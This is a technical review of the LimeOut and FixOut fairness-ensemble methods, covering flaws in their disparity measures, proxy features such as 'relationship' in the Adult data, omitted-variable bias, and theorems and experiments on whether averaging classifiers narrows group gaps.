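Because the second LimeOut paper's formula for predictive equality is faulty, its plots may not show differences in false positive rates. If the software followed the printed formula, they show differences in the share of positive predictions that were wrong. But Alves and colleagues say they calculated their measures with AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that can compute false positive rates correctly, so the mistake may be only in the text.

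However, the group may have written its own code for predictive equality. Both the first FixOut paper and the thesis leave it out of the list of measures the group computed with the toolkit, and mention it separately in the next sentence. The papers alone do not settle the matter. Until someone checks LimeOut's public code, the predictive equality results in the second LimeOut paper are not safe to compare with those in the thesis, which defines the measure correctly.

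It is also unclear which prediction counts as "positive" in the disparity measures, because none of the three studies defines it. On the German data, the precision, recall and accuracy in the thesis are consistent only if about 30 per cent of people are in the positive class, so "positive" there means a bad credit risk. For the HMDA and Taiwanese data, the predicted events are a high-priced loan and a default respectively, so the natural "positive" is again the unfavourable result.

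The choice of positive outcome matters because reversing it swaps the sizes of the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps and flips their signs. In the earlier example of the lender with 200 applicants, the equal opportunity gap is −0.10 and the predictive equality gap is −0.20 when approval is positive. When refusal is positive, they become +0.20 and +0.10, respectively. The demographic parity gap only changes sign.

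If Alves used the same coding for disparity as for precision and recall, the names of the disparity measures in the German results are misleading. The "equal opportunity" gap, which narrowed, would compare how often the model correctly identifies bad risks in each group. The "predictive equality" gap, which didn't narrow, would compare how often it wrongly labels good borrowers as bad risks, which is the more serious mistake for an applicant.

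The plots in the second LimeOut paper also have errors. Two of the five plots for Adult are labeled as equal opportunity, though one of them presumably shows equal accuracy. The plot of disparate impact ratios for HMDA has a scale from −0.2 to 0.2, which leaves out 1, the value that indicates equality.

### People and groups that the measures miss

The abstract of the second LimeOut paper says that the method improves or maintains individual fairness, the principle that people who differ in a sensitive feature but are otherwise similar should get the same decision. Alves and colleagues define this principle but report no measure of it, so no result supports the claim. They could have tested it by changing the recorded sex of each person in the test set and counting how many decisions changed. The ensembles might well have done better than the original models on this test, since averaging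 usually makes a model respond less to such a change.

The group also tested each sensitive feature separately. Bhargava and colleagues had warned that treating features one at a time can lead to unfairness towards people at the intersection of two groups, such as black women. Imagine a lender with equal numbers of applicants in four groups:

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
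| White | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Black | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The demographic parity gap is zero for both sex and race, yet white women and black men are much less likely to get a loan than the other applicants. The researchers would not have detected such a pattern in either an original model or an ensemble.

Their groups are also very broad. Alves compares white people in the Adult data with everyone else, so black, Asian and Native American people form a single group. If the ensemble helped one of these groups and harmed another, the overall gap might not change. The marital status groups are people who live with a civilian spouse and everyone else, so the second group includes people who never married, widows and people married to members of the armed forces.

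The table of significance tests also has no results for the cases marked with dashes. For example, it has no test for race in the bagging models trained on Adult, although a model that hardly uses race can still have a large gap between races.

The tweet experiments measured how much the ensembles relied on the sensitive words, but not disparity between groups. To find out whether the ensembles reduced the bias against African-American English, Alves and colleagues would have needed to compare how often the original model and the ensemble wrongly flagged inoffensive tweets in each dialect. Words outside the sensitive list could have kept the difference between dialects as large as before.

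### Tests by other researchers

There seems to be no independent test of how LimeOut or FixOut affects disparity. The one outside replication, by Emmanuel and Mitrofanova, describes several measures of group fairness in its introduction but reports only LIME contributions in its section on fairness. Its data would have allowed it to compute such measures, since they cover 1,545 men and 3,312 women and the researchers treated gender as sensitive. There also seems to be no independent evaluation of any kind from 2023 to 2026. FixOut's news page lists no new experiments after the thesis, only the start-up project.

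The closest recent evidence comes from a different technique. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested hate speech classifiers trained with a penalty for relying on sensitive words, as measured by an explanation method. The penalty improved several fairness measures for race and gender while keeping a good balance with performance, and the effect was consistent across the models tested and on a second dataset. Reducing a text classifier's reliance on sensitive words can therefore reduce disparity. But the result does not show that averaging would have the same effect, because the penalty acts on a single model throughout training, whereas most members of a FixOut ensemble can still use some of the sensitive words freely.

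## Why can disparity remain after sensitive features are removed?

Deleting a sensitive feature removes only one of the ways group membership affects a model's decisions. The groups may also differ in the remaining features, and a retrained model often puts more weight on those that can serve as proxies for the deleted one. The outcomes it learns from may also reflect past discrimination. These problems affect every member of a FixOut ensemble, including the one trained without any sensitive features, and may explain why the ensembles narrowed the gaps on Adult so little.

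### How the other weights change

Statisticians call this shift in weight omitted-variable bias. Suppose a linear formula predicts an outcome from an ordinary feature *x*, with weight *b*, and a sensitive feature *a*, with weight β. If a developer deletes *a* and fits the formula again, the weight on *x* becomes

$$b+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The covariance measures how much *x* and *a* vary together, and the variance measures how much *x* varies. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, notes that collecting more data does not remove the shift. The shift disappears only if *a* has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with *x*.

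For example, let the true score be *x* − 2*a*, where *a* is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 0. The groups are equal in size, and the variance of *x* within each group is 1. The average of *x* is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, so the mean score is 1 in group 0 and −2 in group 1, a gap of 3. Group membership accounts for 2 of this gap, and the difference in *x* accounts for the other 1.

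Across both groups, the covariance of *x* and *a* is −0.25. The variance of *x* is 1.25, because the difference between the group averages adds 0.25 to the variance within each group. Without *a*, the weight on *x* becomes

$$1+(-2)\times\frac{-0.25}{1.25}=1.4$$

The new formula is 1.4*x* − 1.2, which gives a gap of 1.4. The last row of the table averages the two models.

| Model | Score | Gap from *a* | Gap from the true effect of *x* | Gap from extra weight on *x* | Total gap |
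|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With *a* | *x* − 2*a* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Without *a* | 1.4*x* − 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Average of the two | 1.2*x* − *a* − 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Deleting *a* cuts the gap by more than half, but *x* now carries some of the effect of group membership as well as its own. Averaging restores half of the direct effect.

A FixOut ensemble doesn't include the original model, but when the software flags three features, each flagged feature is still an input to half of the ensemble's members. If the other two flagged features don't affect this score, the ensemble's gap is also 2.2. With two flagged features, only a third of the members use *a*, and the gap is 1.93.

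### How much does deletion narrow real gaps?

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, compared models trained with and without a sensitive feature. It was sex for Adult, age for the German credit data and apparently race for COMPAS. These are the differences between groups in the share given the positive prediction, in percentage points:

| | All features | Sensitive feature deleted |
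|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear model | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Adult, neural network | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| German credit, linear model | 26 | 23 |
| German credit, neural network | 23 | 17 |
| COMPAS, linear model | 35 | 22 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35 | 25 |

Deleting sensitive features always narrowed the gap, but it had little effect on Adult. When the researchers deleted both sex and race from the linear model of Adult, the gap between men and women was 17.0 points, the same as with all the features. A model can infer much of the information in the sex column from Adult's other columns.

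### "Relationship" takes over from marital status

One of those columns is relationship, the husband-or-wife feature that rose from fifth place to first in a FixOut ensemble of AdaBoost models. These are the SHAP contributions that Alves and colleagues published for that case, with each feature's rank:

| Feature | Original model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | −2.57 (1st) | −0.16 (9th) |
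| Relationship | 1.15 (5th) | −2.49 (1st) |
| Sex | 0.45 (8th) | 0.25 (7th) |

Alves and colleagues cite the fall in marital status's contribution, to 6 per cent of its original size, as evidence that the ensemble relies less on sensitive features. They don't comment on the relationship feature. The absolute contributions of the two features together fell only from 3.72 to 2.64, which is 71 per cent of the original total.

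The weighted average explains why the contribution of marital status fell so far. If the software used absolute contributions, members trained without marital status had 94 per cent of the weight. That predicts a contribution of −0.15, almost exactly the published figure. All of those members could still use the relationship feature, because it was not listed as sensitive.

This is only one model, and the change of sign may mean little, since SHAP totals in these experiments could change sign with the sampling method. In a second example, Alves used LIME to explain a bagging model trained on the Adult dataset, and the substitution was much weaker. Marital status fell from 1.35 to 0.12, while relationship rose from below 0.07 to 0.22 and entered the top ten in sixth place.

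### Why did the correlation check miss it?

The Lorraine group knew about proxies but left users to list them. Alves looked for high correlations between sensitive and non-sensitive features in all three main datasets and reported finding none.

The check used the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and counted a pair of features as highly correlated if the absolute value was at least 0.75. Pearson's coefficient needs numbers, but relationship and marital status are categories with no natural order. The thesis doesn't explain how Alves turned them into numbers, and the result depends on that choice. Numbering the categories alphabetically, a common default, would put husbands at one end of the relationship scale and wives at the other, although both are married.

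Counting people shows the overlap more clearly. In a profile of the 32,561 rows, YData (2025) lists 13,193 husbands and 1,568 wives. It also lists 14,999 people who are married with a spouse present, including 23 with a spouse in the armed forces. YData doesn't cross-tabulate the two columns, but if all the husbands and wives are among those 14,999 people, the totals give this table:

| | Husband or wife | Any other relationship | All |
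|---|---|---|---|
| Married, spouse present | 14,761 | 238 | 14,999 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 17,562 | 17,562 |

The correlation between being a husband or wife and being married with a spouse present is then 0.985, far above Alves's cut-off.

In the Adult dataset, the relationship feature also reveals the sex of husbands and wives, who make up 45 per cent of the people. Assuming that husbands are men and wives are women, 61 per cent of the men are husbands and 15 per cent of the women are wives. A model trained without sex or marital status can therefore still infer both for these people from the relationship feature.

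A correctly computed coefficient can still miss this kind of overlap if it summarises every category at once. YData's profile flags the relationship feature as highly correlated with sex, but not with marital status, possibly because relationship does not separate divorced people from widowed ones. That would lower the overall score even though relationship identifies married people almost perfectly.

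A cut-off of 0.75 is also too high to catch weaker proxies. In the worked example, *x* and *a* have a correlation of only −0.45, yet deleting *a* raised the weight on *x* by 40 per cent. Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose a dataset has nine features like *x*, all normally distributed and independent of one another within each group. A classifier could guess a person's group correctly 69 per cent of the time from any one of them and 93 per cent of the time from all nine.

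Gender can also be inferred from the other details in real loan applications. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used public data from an international lender to predict applicants' gender from those details. The predictions were up to 91 per cent accurate, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an account by one of the researchers.

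Adding relationship to the list of sensitive features would not fully solve the problem, because the member trained without marital status could still use relationship, and vice versa. The user would need to remove both columns together, as Alves did with groups of words in the tweet experiments.

Removing every proxy can also make the model useless. In the worked example, removing both *a* and *x* closes the gap but gives everyone the same score of −0.5.

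### Labels that record past discrimination

So far, this section has treated the outcomes in the data as fair. Žliobaitė describes an imaginary society that pays people 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but pays immigrants 500 less. In a sample of ten people, the immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6. A formula fitted to education and ethnicity predicts every salary exactly, so it reproduces the full penalty.

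Without ethnicity, the fitted formula is 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The average gap between natives and immigrants falls from 760 to 333. It would be 260 if a year of education still counted for 100, so 73 of the penalty on immigrants remains through the higher weight on education. Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the sensitive feature is likely to amplify discrimination in most realistic cases. In this example, deletion more than halved the original gap, so the conclusion holds only in comparison with the gap of 260.

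The formula that includes the penalty would also score highest on accuracy, because the test data contain the same penalty. Žliobaitė therefore calls accuracy a flawed measure when the data are discriminatory. A small loss of accuracy after an intervention may mean the model has stopped copying unfair decisions, and an ensemble that matches the original model's accuracy may still be copying them.

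Biased labels can also hide a disparity. Suppose two groups each have 100 equally good employees, but managers rate 90 in group A and 60 in group B as good. A model that reproduces these ratings has an equal opportunity gap of zero when measured against the ratings, but −0.30 when measured against the employees' actual performance.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, Amazon removed names and gender from the data for software that rated job applicants, but the software still discriminated against women because Amazon had trained it on its current employees, who were mostly men. Amazon discovered this before using the software on real applicants because it had kept the gender data it needed to check.

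Ghili and colleagues report that 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. The labels may record people's incomes correctly, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination by employers and how much to differences in hours or occupation. Removing the sex column doesn't change the labels, so every classifier in an ensemble is still trained on labels that contain this gap.

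### When removal harms the disadvantaged group

In the worked example, the model used group membership to lower group 1's scores, so deleting that feature helped the group on average. If membership instead raises their scores, deleting it hurts them. Suppose the true score is *x* + 0.5*a* and everything else stays the same. The gap is 0.5 with *a* in the model and 0.9 without it. Averaging the two models gives a gap of 0.7, so an ensemble would widen the original gap, though by less than deletion would.

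INSEAD Knowledge gives an example from lending. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as creditworthy as a man with five, and most past borrowers were men. A model without gender data treats every applicant with three years of experience like a typical man with three years and refuses them all, including women who would have repaid their loans.

Kelley and colleagues tested this by training models under rules that imitated different countries' laws. Banning the use of gender, as the United States does, substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. INSEAD Knowledge reports that discrimination increased nearly 2.8 times and profits fell by about 0.25 per cent. The discrimination measure compares the share of approved men who turn out to be good borrowers with the same share for approved women. INSEAD Knowledge doesn't give the gap before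 or after the ban, so the increase could be from a very small base.

The study also shows that the linear example does not apply to every model. Omitted-variable bias explained the discrimination in statistical models such as logistic regression. More complex machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, and their discrimination arose because excluding gender changed which features the training procedure built and selected.

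In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform and found evidence of harm to women. The platform's model used neither race nor gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to different groups should earn similar returns, so a higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group. The table shows the annual returns and how approval rates would change if the model also used race and gender.

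| Borrowers | Annual return | Change in approval rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 |
| Black | 7.7% | −3 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | +1 |

The platform had overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Leaving out race and gender therefore made it harder for women to get loans and easier for Black applicants. Yet the model's overall performance barely changed. The probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, so a developer who compared only this figure would see no reason to worry about removing them.

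The lender did not disclose its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs. They also used estimates of borrowers' race and gender, because American lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans. But the lender's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

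### Are some proxies legitimate?

A feature can carry information about a sensitive one and still be a good reason for a decision. Income may differ between racial groups, for example, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan.

Some fairness methods permit certain links between sensitive features and decisions. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) describes a search for proxies in which the user can exempt one variable with a justified use. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) counts a person's name or home language as a possible proxy, but permits sensitive features to affect decisions by routes that don't pass through a proxy. American lending law also permits some disparities. Coots and colleagues explain that if a neutral practice produces a disparity, the lender must show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose,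 and that courts have accepted only assessing creditworthiness as such a purpose.

This argument justifies using a feature to predict the outcome, but not to infer group membership. In the first worked example, it supports a weight of 1 on *x*, but not the extra 0.4. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a way to separate these two uses. An auditor trains one model with the sensitive feature and one without it, then compares how heavily each uses the suspected proxy. If the difference is small, the suspected proxy is useful for something other than inferring group membership.

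Comparing a model's weights before and after race is removed can miss discrimination reflected in the labels. If employers underpaid graduates of a college that mainly black students attended, a model could learn to penalize that college even with race among its inputs. Removing race might then barely change the college's weight, even though that weight still reflected discrimination.

On Adult, keeping the relationship feature is hard to justify if the user has already listed sex and marital status as sensitive, because "husband" reveals both. Hours worked per week also increased disparity in Little and colleagues' tests, but keeping that feature is easier to justify because working longer hours is a plausible direct reason for earning more. If the user keeps it, some of the disparity will probably remain.

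## When is an average of classifiers fairer than the classifiers in it?

Averaging classifiers' scores also averages their gaps in mean score between groups, so an ensemble can have a smaller gap than every one of its members only if some members favour one group and some favour the other. This rule doesn't hold for gaps in decisions, because applying a threshold to the average score can create a gap that no member had or remove one that every member had.

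### Picking one classifier at random

The easiest ensemble to analyse picks one of its classifiers at random for each case instead of averaging them, much as a court assigns each defendant to one of its judges. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of ensemble.

Suppose the system picks classifier *t* with probability $w_t$, and that this classifier approves a share $a_{t,A}$ of group A and $a_{t,B}$ of group B. The ensemble's expected demographic parity gap is then

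$$G=\sum_t w_t a_{t,B}-\sum_t w_t a_{t,A}=\sum_t w_t\,(a_{t,B}-a_{t,A})$$

The ensemble's gap is the weighted average of its members' gaps. If every member has a gap of zero, so does the ensemble. If all the gaps have the same sign, the ensemble's gap lies between the smallest and the largest, so the fairest member alone would do at least as well. Gaps with opposite signs can cancel. For example, gaps of −0.20 and +0.10 average to zero if the system picks the second classifier twice as often as the first. But cancelling doesn't always help. An equal mix of classifiers with gaps of −0.30 and +0.02 has a gap of −0.14, which is far worse than the second classifier alone.

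Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give an example in which cancellation also allows higher accuracy. A classifier uses a single feature, on which women have low values and men have high ones. The half of the women with the lowest values and the half of the men with the highest values should be accepted. Any single cut-off that accepts some people and refuses others accepts a larger share of one sex. A single cut-off is therefore fair only if it accepts everyone or no one, and in either case it is right 50 per cent of the time.

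One unfair classifier accepts the lower half of the women and no men, so it is right about all the women and half the men, or 75 per cent of people. Another accepts the upper half of the men and no women, and is also right 75 per cent of the time. If we pick between them with equal probability, we accept 25 per cent of each sex and expected accuracy stays at 75 per cent. The gain comes entirely from allowing unfair classifiers, because the expected accuracy of a random pick is only the average of the classifiers' accuracies.

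The same algebra covers the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps, because the choice of classifier doesn't change who repaid and who defaulted. It fails for predictive value, the share of approved people who repay, because each classifier approves a different number of people. In this invented example, each classifier has the same predictive value in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
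|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 9 of 10 approved repay (90%) | 36 of 40 approved repay (90%) |
| Classifier 2 | 20 of 40 approved repay (50%) | 5 of 10 approved repay (50%) |
| Random pick, on average | 14.5 of 25 approved repay (58%) | 20.5 of 25 approved repay (82%) |

Most of group A's approvals come from the less reliable classifier and most of group B's come from the more reliable one, so the mix has a gap of 24 percentage points.

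A random pick can also satisfy a fairness criterion in a way that few people would accept. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe one classifier that accepts every woman and no man, and another that does the reverse. An equal mix gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, which they count as equal treatment. But whichever classifier the system picks decides by sex alone, so anyone who judges models by their inputs would object to both classifiers and to the mix.

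### Mean scores in a feature-ablated ensemble

FixOut averages its members' probabilities instead of picking one member, but the same rule applies to mean scores. If $m_t$ is the gap between the groups' mean probabilities under member *t*, the ensemble's gap is $\sum_t w_t m_t$. When all the members' gaps have the same sign and the fully ablated model has the smallest, no choice of positive weights gives the ensemble a smaller gap than that model's.

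With logistic regression, we can work out some of the gaps before training. An unregularised logistic regression that includes a column for sex always fits the training data so that the mean probability for each sex equals the share of that sex with the positive outcome. On Adult, where 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women are high earners, every member that keeps sex therefore has a mean-score gap of −0.20, whatever other features it lacks. (Regularisation and SMOTE would change the figure in the Lorraine group's experiments.)

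The table adds invented gaps for the two members without sex. The weights are those calculated earlier from the Adult ranking.

| Member | Mean-score gap | Simple weight | FixOut's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without marital status | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.157 |
| Without race | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| Without sex | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| Without all three | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.724 |
| Ensemble | | −0.185 | −0.163 |

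Both ensembles have a smaller gap than the original model, which also uses sex and so starts at −0.20. Both have a larger gap than the fully ablated model. Even if the two members that don't use sex had no gap, the simple average would still have a gap of −0.10.

The fully ablated model does not always have the smallest gap, because some sensitive features raise the disadvantaged group's scores. The rule also doesn't apply to the learned average in Alves's thesis, which can give a member a negative weight and passes the result through a curve.

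In the usual case, though, the argument for averaging has to be that it predicts more accurately than the fully ablated model, and the developer accepts a larger gap in mean scores than that model would give. The Lorraine group compared the disparities of the ensembles only with those of the original models, so its results don't show how much larger the gap is.

### What a threshold does to the rule

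People receive an ensemble's decisions rather than its mean scores. Suppose three classifiers each accept a third of group A and a third of group B. In group A they all accept the same people, but in group B no person is accepted by more than one classifier. If the ensemble accepts anyone whom at least two classifiers accept, it accepts a third of group A and nobody in group B.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Majority |
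|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first third | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A, second third | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A, last third | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B, first third | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B, second third | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| B, last third | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

Every classifier has a demographic parity gap of zero, but the majority vote accepts a third of group A and nobody in group B. Picking a classifier at random would accept a third of each group.

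Averaging probabilities, as FixOut does, has the same problem. If each classifier gives 0.9 to the people it accepts and 0.2 to everyone else, the first third of group A averages 0.9 and the rest average 0.2, while everyone in group B averages (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43. Both groups have a mean score of 0.43, but at a threshold of 0.5 the ensemble accepts a third of group A and nobody in group B. At a threshold of 0.4, it accepts all of group B and still only a third of group A.

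A threshold can also remove a gap that every member shares. Suppose three classifiers all accept the same 50 of 100 people in group A, and each accepts 40 of 100 in group B. If 50 people in group B get two votes each and 20 get one, for a total of 120, a majority vote accepts 50 people in each group, although every member has a gap of −0.10.

To predict the ensemble's gap in decisions, we therefore need to know both the members' own gaps and how far their acceptances overlap within each group.

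### Theorems about combined decisions

Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento studied a related problem, in which several separate decisions determine one result. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), they define individual fairness as requiring that any two people's chances of acceptance differ by no more than the distance assigned to that pair. Averaging two fair sets of chances preserves this property, because the difference between two people's averages cannot exceed the average of their differences. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the average can violate it, because people at 0.499 and 0.501 then receive opposite decisions.

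One of their examples is a student who applies to several colleges and needs only one offer. They prove that colleges that are each fair can form an unfair system, even if every student applies to all of them. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart and have chances of 0.2 and 0.3 at each of two colleges. The students' chances of at least one offer are 0.36 and 0.51, which differ by 0.15, more than the distance between them.

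Dwork and Ilvento also found a condition that prevents this. Adding a fair college to a fair system keeps the system fair if both give everyone at least an even chance of an offer. If the students have chances of 0.5 and 0.6 at each of two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and 0.84, which are 0.09 apart. These calculations assume that colleges decide independently, but the members of a FixOut ensemble do not, because they share most of their inputs and all their training data.

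Group measures can get worse even when individuals become more alike. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance at each attempt, while half of the other group has a chance of 1 and the other half has a chance of 0.5. Both groups average 0.75 after one attempt. After two, the averages are 0.9375 and 0.875, although the lowest individual chance has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

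Bian (2026), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, analysed weighted votes directly. Bian's measure, "discriminative risk", is the share of people whose predicted class changes when only their sensitive features change. For person *x*, let $\phi(x)$ be the total weight of the members whose prediction changes, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the margin, the difference in weight between the winning class and the runner-up. The vote can change only if $\phi(x)$ is at least half of $\gamma(x)$. From this, Bian derives two upper limits on the ensemble's discriminative risk *R*:

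$$R\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\phi(x)}{\gamma(x)}\right],\qquad R\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\phi(x)^2}{\gamma(x)^2}\right]$$

The proofs don't assume that members make independent mistakes. But the margin is never more than 1, so the first limit is always at least twice the members' average risk and can't be used to show that voting helped, though the second limit can. Suppose ten equally weighted members agree about everyone, and each changes its prediction for a tenth of people when their recorded sex changes.

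| Discriminative risk | Each member changes for a different tenth | All change for the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First limit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second limit | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Actual vote | 0 | 0.10 |

Voting removes the risk when sex affects the classifiers' predictions in different cases, but has no effect when it affects them in the same cases. Bian concedes that biases cancel out less obviously than errors do. The limits also become useless when the vote margin is near zero.

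A fully ablated model has a discriminative risk of zero for the features it lacks, so no ensemble can score lower on this measure either. Bian adds that a discriminative risk of zero does not make a model fair.

Another theorem, from *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025), gives a condition under which a majority vote keeps a fairness standard that the developer has already made each member meet. This condition, "competence", concerns the share of members that are wrong about a person. For any *t* below a half, that share must fall between *t* and a half at least as often as it falls between a half and 1 − *t*. If this holds among the people in each group who should get the positive prediction, the vote's true positive rate in each group is at least the members' average. The ensemble then meets any minimum true positive rate that every member meets.

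When the classifiers in an ensemble make independent mistakes, a true positive rate above 50 per cent is enough for competence. In the three-classifier example, each classifier accepted only a third of the people. If all of those people deserved acceptance, each classifier's true positive rate would be only a third. The vote failed badly in the group where the classifiers disagreed.

The gap between groups has a much weaker guarantee, because voting can help one group more than the other. For three independent members with a true positive rate of *p*, the majority's rate is $3p^2-2p^3$, which gives these results:

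| Members' rates in the two groups | Members' gap | Vote's rates | Vote's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.972 and 0.896 | 0.076 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.784 and 0.648 | 0.136 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.648 and 0.352 | 0.296 |

In the second row, both groups do better but the gap between them grows. Rystrøm and colleagues consider such a gap less worrying because no group has fallen below the level the developer set. That view is reasonable for detecting a disease, where a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't harm another. It is less convincing when people compete for a fixed number of jobs or loans.

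Even the minimum rate is hard to guarantee for small groups, because a member of the ensemble can meet it on one sample and miss it on the next. If the validation and test sets each contain 60 people in the group who should get the positive prediction, the researchers' formula requires a true positive rate of about 65 per cent on the validation set for 95 per cent confidence that the member will reach 50 per cent on the test set.

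### Ordinary ensembles in practice

Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, tested 168 ensembles, most of them posted by users of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The models predicted outcomes in the Adult and German credit data, the survival of *Titanic* passengers, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. All the models used the protected feature as an input. The researchers averaged results over ten runs.

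One paper describes the 2017 work on random picks as proof that an average of classifiers is always fairer than the classifiers in it. This is wrong, because when the classifiers' gaps all have the same sign, their weighted average can't be smaller in magnitude than the smallest gap. The paper's experiments are still useful because they show what happens when a threshold is applied.

One ensemble averaged the probabilities of nine different models and had a demographic parity gap of −0.203 between women and men. Removing two of the nine narrowed it to −0.148, although those two were fair when used alone. Under a random pick, removing the fairest members would have widened the gap. (The paper says that this ensemble predicts income from the German credit data. Predicting income is the task for Adult, so it is unclear which dataset the figures describe.)

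Another ensemble, trained on the Adult dataset, combined a logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model and a decision tree. Its gap was −0.14 when it averaged probabilities and −0.07 when each model had one vote. The two differ because the decision tree gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, so it pulled the average further than the other models, whose probabilities were less extreme. Switching from votes to averages changed 558 of 9,049 decisions and raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83. In at least one other ensemble, averaging was fairer than voting.

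FixOut's members all use the same algorithm, so a difference this large is less likely. Still, a member that gives more extreme probabilities than the others has more influence on decisions than its weight alone would give it.

Making the members more random did not reduce disparity when Gohar and colleagues compared random forests with extra trees, a variant that also chooses each feature's split point at random. The extra trees were less fair on three datasets and no different on German credit. A second layer of models that learned how to combine the members' predictions narrowed the demographic parity gap by 31.8 per cent on average but reduced accuracy by 6.5 per cent.

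### Why do studies of deep ensembles disagree?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks, usually with the same design and training data. The networks differ because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data.

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that these ensembles help most where a single network does worst. In a task with 100 image classes, they compared the ten classes on which one network was most accurate with the ten on which it was least accurate. An ensemble of 20 ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 92.0 to 94.2 per cent on the best classes and from 49.7 to 59.1 per cent on the worst. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, very few of which showed blond men. Accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4 to 21.8 per cent, so almost four in five were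 still misclassified.

They attribute this to disagreement between the networks. Averaging can correct a mistake only if some of the networks didn't make it, and two ResNet18 networks gave different answers for about 40 per cent of the images in the worst classes and 8 per cent in the best.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks and studied 15 combinations of prediction task and protected group, using two sets of face photographs and one of chest X-rays. The table shows how some results changed, in percentage points, from the average single network to an ensemble of ten. A positive number in the last two columns means the gap grew.

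| Photographs | Predicted | Groups | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age | Race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | Gender | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | Age | Gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but the gaps that changed most widened. The changes on the X-rays were smaller, at most 0.8 of a point. For age prediction on FairFace, the true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women, while the false positive rate fell for both. The gap between men and women therefore widened even though predictions became more accurate for both.

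Schweighofer and colleagues also trace the effect to disagreement. Where ensembles changed the gaps, the networks disagreed much more about one group than about the other. To test whether disagreement was the cause, they had networks tell T-shirts from shirts, with two pictures in each example. The two pictures were identical for one group, but for the other they showed different garments of the same type, so different networks could learn to rely on different pictures. Averaging helped only the second group. They then blended the second picture with random noise. The less noise, the more the networks disagreed about that group and the more the gap changed.

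The two studies therefore agree about the mechanism. Applying the earlier error formula to each group separately shows why it can work in either direction. Let *E* be the ensemble's squared error in a group, *L* the members' average error and *S* their spread. Then

$$E_B-E_A=(L_B-L_A)-(S_B-S_A)$$

If the classifiers in an ensemble make more mistakes on group B than on group A and also disagree more about group B, averaging them narrows the gap in errors between the groups, unless the extra disagreement is large enough to reverse the gap. If they instead disagree more about group A, averaging widens the gap.

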